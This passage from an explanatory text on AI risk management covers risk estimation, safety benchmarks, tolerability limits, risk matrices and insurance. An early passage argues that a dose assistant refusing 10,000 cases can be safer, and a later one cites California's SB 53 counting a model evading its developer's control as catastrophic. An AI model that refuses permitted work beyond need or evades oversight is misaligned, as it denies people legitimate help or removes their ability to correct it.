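A failure rate may be the wrong thing to measure, even if it is measured perfectly. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions, so it depends on what somebody required. The dose assistant could follow its specification 999,999 times in a million and, in some of those cases, still recommend an overdose because a kidney test was out of date.

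A less reliable system can be safer. If two versions of the assistant are each used for 100,000 patients, one might always recommend a dose and get 100 of them dangerously wrong, while the other refuses to answer in 10,000 cases and gets one dangerously wrong. The second version fails to do its job far more often, but it does less harm as long as doctors have time to work out 10,000 doses by hand. Engineers using IEC 61508 count only dangerous failures towards the SIL, so stopping a machine unnecessarily does not lower a safeguard's SIL.

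When people misuse a system, its reliability increases the danger. A chatbot that writes working malicious software nine times in ten is more dangerous than one that manages it once in ten. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to look for cases where a system succeeds at something people don't want, as well as cases where it fails at something they do. They expect the unwanted successes to cause more harm in advanced AI, and developers have fewer tests for them.

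### Estimating risk without failure data

Analysts can estimate a harm that nobody can measure directly. In probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use, they break a path to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method for general-purpose AI. For each feature of a model and each area of life it could affect, assessors write scenarios, record their evidence and assumptions, and choose a likelihood band and one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

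With invented probabilities, a calculation might run as follows. The assessors put the chance that a model can plan a serious cyberattack at 50%, the chance that someone then uses it for one at 20%, and the chance that this attack causes $300 million in damage at 3%:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.003

That is about 1 in 330, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Damage of $300 million is severity level 2, so the table gives risk level 4. If the 20% should have been 2%, the risk level would be 3.

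Broad bands suit such guesses because a tenfold error moves the result by only about one level. But they also group very different risks. Level 4 covers both a likely loss of $10 million and a less than 1 in 10 million chance of losing $35 trillion. Kaplan and Garrick objected to measuring risk by average loss for much the same reason.

The method relies on judgement throughout. Assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then adopts the highest remaining estimate. The final report card also shows the highest level found for each group of characteristics. This makes a serious risk harder to overlook, but writing more scenarios can therefore raise a system's score but not lower it. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. The workbook was an early version in its first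 user tests when they published the method.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, use numbers instead of bands. For deliberate misuse, they estimate the expected yearly damage as

R = N × A × P × L

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the damage from a success. Researchers choose representative scenarios, split each into these factors, and estimate every factor as it would be without AI. They then pick a measurable indicator, usually a benchmark score, ask experts how each factor would change as the score rises, and combine the answers in a simulation. Invented figures for one kind of ransomware attack show the arithmetic:

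| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 20 | 2% | $500,000 | $20 million |
| With AI | 120 | 25 | 3% | $500,000 | $45 million |

For a given benchmark task, the experts imagine a model that solves it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate the probability that a criminal gang using it would complete one step of the attack. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges, so it produces a range of possible damage rather than a single figure.

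In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The best AI available around October 2025, which much stronger models have since surpassed, raised the expected damage in seven of the nine, most of all for phishing.

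In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference.

A language model simulated most of these estimators. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted assessed one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For all nine scenarios, the model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

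On the scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these gaps. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the correct value. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

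The human experts were also inconsistent. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. In a small check with a more encouraging result, the researchers sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

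The model's structure can also mislead because it treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, even though easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose 100 attempts with a 1% success rate and 300 attempts with a 5% rate are equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 3%, or 6 successful attacks, but the two cases produce 1 and 15 successful attacks, an average of 8. The method probably also underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, which its designers would model separately.

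Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from the cyber study. They also do not claim in the methodology paper that the approach works for bias or effects on jobs, so for now it leaves out many of the harms in the AI RMF.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmark scores are the main evidence in these estimates, and developers often publish the scores alone as signs of safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that few measure anything like the probability of harm. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale. About 81% test only for kinds of harm the designers already knew about.

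A pass rate is a frequency on a particular set of prompts. To turn it into a frequency in use, one has to know how often people send such prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below is calculated from their refusal rates and query shares. For violence and sexual content, it differs from their published figures, which do not fit their formula.

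| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

In use, the model would answer about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, even though violence looks like its weakest area on the benchmark alone. However, the last column measures exposure rather than harm, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand sexual stories.

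The number of users matters as much as the failure rate. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers who disclose a suicide attempt that caused an injury. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. Because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of these teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%, they estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model. This estimate depends on assumed usage and severity weights and is not a count of injured teenagers.

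Another of their examples shows how a single failure rate can support different conceptions of risk. In a benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted text in 0.6% of attempts to make it do so. If about 1% of the 3.6 million queries a year on a medium-sized platform are such attempts, the model will infringe copyright about 216 times. Yu and colleagues assume that 0.2% of infringements lead to a claim, at an average of about $31,600 each:

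216 × 0.002 × $31,600 ≈ $14,000 a year

A safety engineer would look at the 0.6%, an assessor following the AI RMF would ask how the 216 infringements harmed the writers, and a company's risk manager would enter $14,000 in the risk register.

### Unmeasured risks and rough numbers

NIST gives no failure targets or test lengths in the AI RMF. It lists reasons why AI risk is difficult to measure, and several describe ways the assumptions behind the 3/p rule fail. For example, risks change over a system's life, and laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Other difficulties have little to do with statistics. A company that buys a model may not know how its developer measured risk, there are no agreed metrics, and people can game the metrics that exist.

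NIST also notes that an AI system that takes over human work needs to be compared with a human baseline. If doctors working alone prescribe a dangerous dose once in 500 cases and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000, the assistant might halve the harm while missing a target of one in 10,000. The hospital would still have to check whether the assistant's mistakes affect different patients or are harder to notice.

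NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. Yet in the supermarket's register, a risk without an estimate has no expected cost and can end up at the bottom of the list. A cautious engineer might instead assume the worst while evidence is missing. That may be a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the risk is high.

Rough numbers are one way to avoid leaving the entry blank. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" rise. Numbers also show where people disagree. If two experts both call a risk "serious", one may expect 50 attackers and the other 5,000. The forecasts are hard to check, however, because AI keeps improving while researchers wait for the data, so they cannot easily link a change in attacks to a particular level of AI ability.

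People may repeat a figure without its caveats, so a board that reads "$45 million" may never learn that the number came from a language model playing five experts. The comparison can also omit harms without a number, such as unfair treatment. Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent the first problem by requiring a written scenario and reasons alongside every estimate, but busy readers can skip those.

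An uncertain estimate is good enough for a decision if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve an expected annual loss that experts put between $5 million and $50 million. It would save at least $2.5 million a year, so it is worth its cost anywhere in that range. If the range were $500,000 to $5 million, the saving could be as little as $250,000, and the estimate could not settle the question, though it might show which factor to study next. Similarly, if an estimate of harm may be ten times too low, it can show that a system meets a limit only if it is no more than a tenth of that limit.

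## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Someone has to choose a limit before assessors can compare an estimate with it. The hospital's target for its warning software started from one serious injury in 1,000 years, and no calculation produced that figure. In safety engineering, a regulator or standards committee outside the firm often chooses the limit. ISO 31000 and the AI RMF leave most of that choice to the organisation.

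### Tolerability limits and ALARP

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these boundaries for the chance that a hazard kills a particular person within a year:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
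| Tolerable under conditions | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

An activity in the top region must change or stop, whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For comparison, a person's chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year.

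HSE treats these figures as guidelines, and the upper limits rarely decide a case. British construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial sites.

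Regulators disagree widely about larger disasters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Part of the disagreement is about whether one disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. For an accident with 10 × N deaths, the limit in the Dutch nuclear industry is

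10⁻⁵ / N² a year

so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times rarer. At 1,000 deaths, where N is 100, the limit is one in a billion. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites assumes that such an accident need only be ten times rarer, which would put the limit for 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000.

That guidance, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, has since been replaced or dropped, but it shows how to quantify ALARP. Under the ALARP rule, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned 10 times the benefit as a possible upper limit on the cost.

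Suppose an AI system steers the robots in a warehouse with 20 workers, and each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in a collision. Better sensors that halved this risk would prevent 0.001 deaths a year (20 × 0.00005), a benefit worth £1,650. The company would have to buy the sensors if they cost up to £16,500 a year with a factor of 10, but only up to £4,950 with a factor of 3. HSE expected the factor to rise as a risk approaches the upper limit, but did not say how quickly.

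HSE expects a company to follow established good practice before doing any such calculation, whatever its own risk estimates are. AI developers often have little established practice to follow, so their decisions depend more on their risk estimates, which are less reliable than those for a chemical plant. The limits cause problems even in older industries. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's document, and argue that people often get the targets wrong.

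### Limits that organisations set for themselves

Under ISO 31000, an organisation specifies how much and what type of risk it may take, relative to its objectives. These criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views (ISO, 2018). The supermarket's rule that only risks costing $500,000 or more a year go to the board is one such criterion.

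Ziosi and colleagues describe a related technique, risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that measure, a chain ten times the size could accept roughly ten times the loss, although a wrongly rejected applicant would still lose the same $3,000 in wages.

Some boards would rather not set risk criteria. According to the textbook chapter *Risk assessment process*, directors may fear being accused later of accepting a certain level of harm. But a board without criteria still accepts some level of harm, and it can decide after seeing an estimate that it is low enough. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies have strong incentives to reason this way, which is one of their arguments for setting limits in advance.

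NIST prescribes no risk tolerance in the AI RMF. It says organisations should follow the limits that already exist in their sector and, where there are none, define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. But if a system's negative risk is unacceptable, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm already occurring, and catastrophic risk.

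This is stricter in form than ISO 31000, where stopping an activity is only one of several options. But NIST's examples contain no numbers. If the tenant-screening model wrongly rejects 50 people a year, harm is certainly occurring, but the letting agency would decide whether it is severe. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where nobody has settled how much risk to tolerate.

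### Comparing a death, a fine and discrimination

Many organisations apply their criteria with a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. Suppose a city runs a driverless shuttle bus, cameras that issue parking fines, and a model that ranks families for social housing. The shuttle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in any year. The cameras wrongly fine 30,000 drivers £50 each year. The housing model ranks one ethnic group too low, so 400 of that group's families wait an extra year for a home.

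The city scores severity by the worst effect on any one person and multiplies that score by likelihood. "Rare" means a chance of less than 1% a year, "possible" means 1% to 50%, and "likely" means anything above that.

| | Rare (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal (3) | 3: shuttle kills someone | 6 | 9 |
| Serious (2) | 2 | 4 | 6: housing model discriminates |
| Minor (1) | 1 | 2 | 3: cameras issue wrong fines |

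Discrimination ranks first, and the death ties with the parking fines. A death is surely more than three times as bad as a £50 fine, so the city might score severity as 1, 10 and 100 instead. Or it might score the total money lost, with 1 point for less than £100,000, 2 for up to £1 million and 3 for more. The fines add up to £1.5 million and HSE's figure for a death is £1.65 million, so both would score 3. The 400 families might each spend £200 on storage and travel, or £80,000 in all, which would score 1.

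| Risk | Severity scored 1, 2, 3 | Severity scored 1, 10, 100 | Severity by total money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle kills someone | 3 | **100** | 3 |
| Cameras issue wrong fines | 3 | 3 | **9** |
| Housing model discriminates | **6** | 30 | 3 |

Each scale ranks a different risk first, even though the three systems are the same. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, one matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage, financial loss and reputation if assessors can express them all in common terms, such as money. Using money makes the scores comparable, but here it also ranks discrimination lower, because most of what the families lose has no price. A scale limited to physical injury would include only the shuttle.

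Risk matrices would still have problems even if everyone agreed on a scale. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give similar scores to very different risks. The expected cost of the wrong fines is £1.5 million a year, about 900 times the £1,650 for the shuttle death, but their score on the money scale is only three times as high.

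A matrix can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On the same scale, a 2% chance of losing £110,000 scores 2 × 2 = 4, and a 0.9% chance of losing £10 million scores 1 × 3 = 3. Yet the first has an expected cost of £2,200 a year and the second £90,000. The problem is worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, and Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that many situations fit this pattern, with frequent small losses and rare large ones. AI probably does too, since a chatbot makes many trivial mistakes and may, very rarely, contribute to a disaster.

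Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. They can separate a likely disaster from a rare nuisance, and the Ministry of Defence describes them as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first. They are a poor basis for dividing a budget, because a score doesn't account for what a safety measure would cost or achieve. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report a risk as a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high".

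### Who bears the harm

A total or an average doesn't show how the harm is spread. Between 1994 and 1999, the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, a level HSE would normally call broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on gas heating and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement despite the low average.

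The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a symptom-checking app has a million users and its mistakes kill one of them a year. The average risk is 1 in a million a year, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. But if the app makes fatal mistakes only about a disease that 5,000 users have, those users face a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the upper limit for the public.

The city's housing model could even improve the average wait. If 7,000 other families get a home three weeks sooner, they gain 21,000 weeks in total, while the 400 families who wait an extra year lose 20,800. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether only the total matters or also how the waiting is distributed. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr described a value system in which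 disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, and thought that democracies combine it with concern for the total.

Giving extra weight to long waits would count against the housing model, but only a comparison between the ethnic groups would reveal the discrimination.

### Whether benefits can outweigh rights

Some people hold that no weighting could justify the housing model, because the 400 families have a right to equal treatment. Similarly, a contributor to a forum on StandICT.eu, the website of a European standards project, wrote that an AI system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a fundamental right. This is a practical question in the European Union, because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in one process.

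In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the European Commission's original wording, which required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" in view of the state of the art. They argued that this requirement was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would not make AI more trustworthy. They favoured the European Parliament's draft amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis.

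HSE similarly objects to any rule that always demands the best available technology. Taken literally, such a rule would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. For the city, "as far as possible" might mean spending another £5 million on tests to spare one family a month's wait.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can answer the objection from rights by distinguishing a violation that the city knows about from the chance of one that it doesn't. The objection would be strong if the analysis allowed the city to discriminate whenever the benefits were large enough, but once the city knows that its model ranks an ethnic group too low, it should correct or withdraw the model. Before then, it has to decide how many groups to test and how thoroughly, and no amount of testing reduces the chance of discrimination to zero. A ban on any risk to rights would rule out every housing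 model and human housing officers too.

Rights law also allows some balancing. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law may limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. This balancing differs from adding up harms and benefits because whoever limits a right must justify the limit, and a large total benefit to other people is not enough by itself.

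Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a medley of product safety law and fundamental rights law, and warn that it may deliver too little of both. For example, an assessor used to product safety might approve the housing model because its overall error rate is low, and the city might then treat the approval as proof that it had respected everyone's rights. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, instead counts the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's shortcomings.

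*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* gives a more favourable reading, connecting the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to precaution, proportionality and ALARP. On this reading, a provider's duties depend on how severe and uncertain the risk is.

HSE's three regions suggest a possible compromise. Above the upper limit everyone has an unconditional claim to protection, and below it costs and benefits count. A regulator could forbid any known gap between ethnic groups that exceeds a certain size and apply ALARP to the remaining risk. But HSE's limits are probabilities of death, and discrimination has no accepted equivalent. The final AI Act says only that the provider's residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and a draft European standard contains criteria for that judgement.

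### Thresholds for advanced AI

For the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers and developers have at least put figures on severity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

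The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under the law without meeting OpenAI's definition.

Neither definition includes a probability. HSE also uses the figure of 50 deaths, but sets a limit on how often an event that deadly can be expected to happen. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds.

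One possible capability threshold is that a model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. Murray and colleagues point out that such a threshold measures a source of risk, not the risk itself. Testers can check what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate how many people would die as a result, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

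Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Researchers would then model how a capability could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose a model may add no more than 0.001 (1 in 1,000) to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, and 20 criminal groups might attempt one. Researchers estimate that a model that can find security flaws adds 0.00002 to each group's chance of success, and one that can also write working attacks adds 0.0002. Across all 20 groups, the first model adds about 0.0004, which is within the limit, and the second adds about 0.004, which is four times the limit. The ability to write working attacks therefore becomes the capability threshold, and a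 company whose model reaches it needs safeguards that cut the added risk by at least three quarters.

The method depends on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet determine them. They acknowledge that a company facing a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the figures, or the company could have a different assessor estimate each step, so that no one assessor controls the result. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, but they encourage companies to experiment with them now, because companies already accept some risk whenever they decide to release a model.

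Khlaaf and West object that AI companies and AI safety organisations are deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision that belongs to the public. Starr held that the technical expert's job in a democracy ended with estimating the risk. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers go further and use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits than those for other dangerous technologies, especially in military uses. They criticise companies for promising to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a probability. They also fault Google DeepMind for using a safety case to produce a safety target, when engineers use safety cases to show that a system meets a target set beforehand.

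Their complaint about missing numbers is well founded. California's elected legislature partly addressed it in SB 53, passed after their paper, by defining what counts as catastrophic, but it didn't say what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Their account of history is weaker. The Canvey Island case supports it, since ministers and Parliament took part. But aviation regulators arrived at their limit of one in a billion partly through an assumption they called arbitrary, and according to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries.

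It is also hard to show that developers weakened the limit for general-purpose models, because no limit existed. The argument is stronger for particular uses, such as controlling part of a power station. Limits for power stations already exist, and Khlaaf and West are right that a model used in one should have to meet them.

### Shifting baselines and combined risks

Developers often judge a new model by how much risk it adds. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure this added risk against different baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a rival's model. If a company compares each model with its previous one and allows up to 10% more risk each time, the risk can more than double over eight releases that each meet the limit.

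Koessler and colleagues would state the added risk in absolute terms because percentages can also mislead. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a limit for safety-critical uses because, they argue, AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

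Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Under their 2025 frameworks, Meta may stop a release or further development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. This margin is meant to cover errors in testing, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment.

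There is also no agreed way to combine risks. US regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which they could do because the three limits used the same measure. An AI developer cannot add the chance of a cyberattack to a gap in how a model treats ethnic groups, because the two are measured differently.

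Most developers' frameworks judge each risk separately, and it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Capability thresholds are also badly suited to discrimination, because tests of what a model can do may not reveal whether it discriminates. A developer could keep a model below every threshold for weapons and hacking without having decided how much discrimination is acceptable.

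## Removing, reducing, insuring or accepting a risk

The three approaches differ in which responses they offer when a risk exceeds the limit, and in whether they rank those responses. Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI assistant, built on a general-purpose model, to answer questions about orders and deliveries. In 20,000 of its million chats a year, customers ask about their medicines instead, and the assistant answers. One of these answers in 100 is dangerous, such as telling someone on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen for a headache, and one dangerous answer in 20 leads to an injury, for a total of ten injuries a year.

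### Ranked and unranked responses

Safety engineers following Guide 51 first try to make the product safer, then add guards and other protective devices, and rely on warnings, instructions and training last. Ziosi and colleagues explain that they use this order because a safety feature built into the product will probably keep working, whereas a guard can break or someone can get round it, and users may ignore a warning.

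The pharmacy's engineers would therefore first ask whether the assistant needs to write its own answers. If it could only choose among fixed replies about orders, it couldn't give medical advice. If that proved impractical, they would add a filter that spots questions about medicines and passes them to a pharmacist. A notice telling customers not to rely on the assistant for medical advice would come last.

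ISO 31000 lists options for treating a risk without ranking them. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment* reproduces the options from the 2009 edition, which include sharing a risk with another party, retaining it by informed decision, and taking more of it to pursue an opportunity. Engineers Australia names insurance as a form of sharing. Managers choose by weighing how much an option helps their objectives against its cost and effort, according to the engineering website Accendo Reliability, and they can combine several options.

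NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a high-priority risk, again in no order of preference. It also asks organisations to decide whether a system should go ahead at all, to consider alternatives that don't use AI, and to make someone responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves. The pharmacy would have to consider, for example, a telephone line staffed by pharmacists. It would also have to record the unmitigated risk to its customers, even if it had insured itself against their claims.

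| Response | Safety engineering | ISO 31000 | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the assistant to fixed replies about orders | Safer design | Remove the source | Mitigate |
| Pass questions about medicines to a pharmacist | Protective measure | Change the likelihood | Mitigate |
| Phone customers who got a dangerous answer | Protective measure | Change the consequences | Mitigate |
| Tell customers not to rely on the assistant | Warning | Change the likelihood | Mitigate |
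| Close the assistant | Removes the hazard | Avoid | Avoid |
| Buy liability insurance | No place in the order | Share | Transfer |
| Pay claims as they arise | Only for the risk left after other measures | Retain | Accept |
| Advertise the assistant as a health adviser | No place in the order | Take more risk for an opportunity | Not listed |

Promoting the assistant, as in the last row, is less reckless than it looks. It could prevent injuries overall if the assistant warned customers about more dangerous combinations of medicines than it recommended. An engineer working down the list of controls might never consider this possibility.

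### Fewer injuries or a different payer

Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. They exclude transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm. To see why the distinction matters, suppose each injury costs the customer $50,000, and one injured customer in five wins full compensation from the pharmacy.

| Response | Injuries a year | Yearly cost to the pharmacy | Yearly cost to everyone |
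|---|---|---|---|
| Pay claims as they arise | 10 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Buy insurance | 10 | $130,000 | $530,000 |
| Write terms of use that defeat half the claims | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Show a warning that one customer in ten follows | 9 | $90,000 | $450,000 |
| Add a filter that catches 90% of medicine questions | 1 | $210,000 | $250,000 |
| Allow only fixed replies | 0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

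The last column adds the cost of the measure to the customers' losses. As with the supermarket, it leaves out compensation, but it includes the $30,000 of the premium that covers the insurer's expenses and profit.

Managers who looked only at the pharmacy's own costs would choose the terms of use, which prevent no injuries. When everyone's costs are counted, the filter is cheapest if it catches more than 80% of the medicine questions, and fixed replies are cheaper below that rate. A filter can get worse as customers change their phrasing, but fixed replies don't have that weakness, which is why the engineers put design first.

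Insurance doesn't prevent the injuries to the ten customers, but changing who pays still matters to them. A customer who wins a case against a small pharmacy may get nothing if the pharmacy goes bankrupt, and insurance makes it more likely that the customer is paid.

The pharmacy would also find it hard to pass the cost to the model's developer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a CSIS study of the American market, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Several large developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims for bodily injury. If the pharmacy pays $40,000 a year for the model, the cap would be $40,000, which is less than the cost of one injury. A company may also be held to what its assistant tells people. IAPP's *How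 AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised.

### How insurance could reduce harm

Insurance could reduce injuries if insurers charged careless companies more or refused to cover them. An essay on the OECD's AI website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, recommends that insurers make testing, bias checks and incident plans a condition of full cover, and reward good practice with lower premiums. CSIS cites as precedents the fire insurers who founded the American association that drafts fire codes, and the car insurers who funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

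Premiums alone would not give the pharmacy enough reason to buy the filter, because they reflect only the harm that the law makes it pay for. Its insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year in claims and charges $130,000. With the filter, expected claims would fall to $10,000 and the premium, at the same markup, to $13,000. The pharmacy would be spending $200,000 on the filter to save $117,000 on its premium. If every injured customer won compensation, the filter would cut the premium from $650,000 to $65,000 and easily pay for itself.

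If the insurer instead made a filter a condition of cover, the pharmacy would have to choose between paying $213,000 for the filter and the insurance and going uninsured. It would probably pay if suppliers refused to deal with an uninsured pharmacy, and CSIS reports that business customers routinely demand proof of insurance.

Insurance can also increase risk, because a company that no longer pays for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by checking what clients do, but AI insurers often don't know which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist.

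Cyber insurance is the usual model for AI insurance, but its record is disputed. The OECD essay credits it with raising security standards across industry. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS replies that these insurers lacked shared incident data and any way to inspect clients' security, and that AI insurers could do better with both. That is plausible, but neither is yet in place for AI.

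### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

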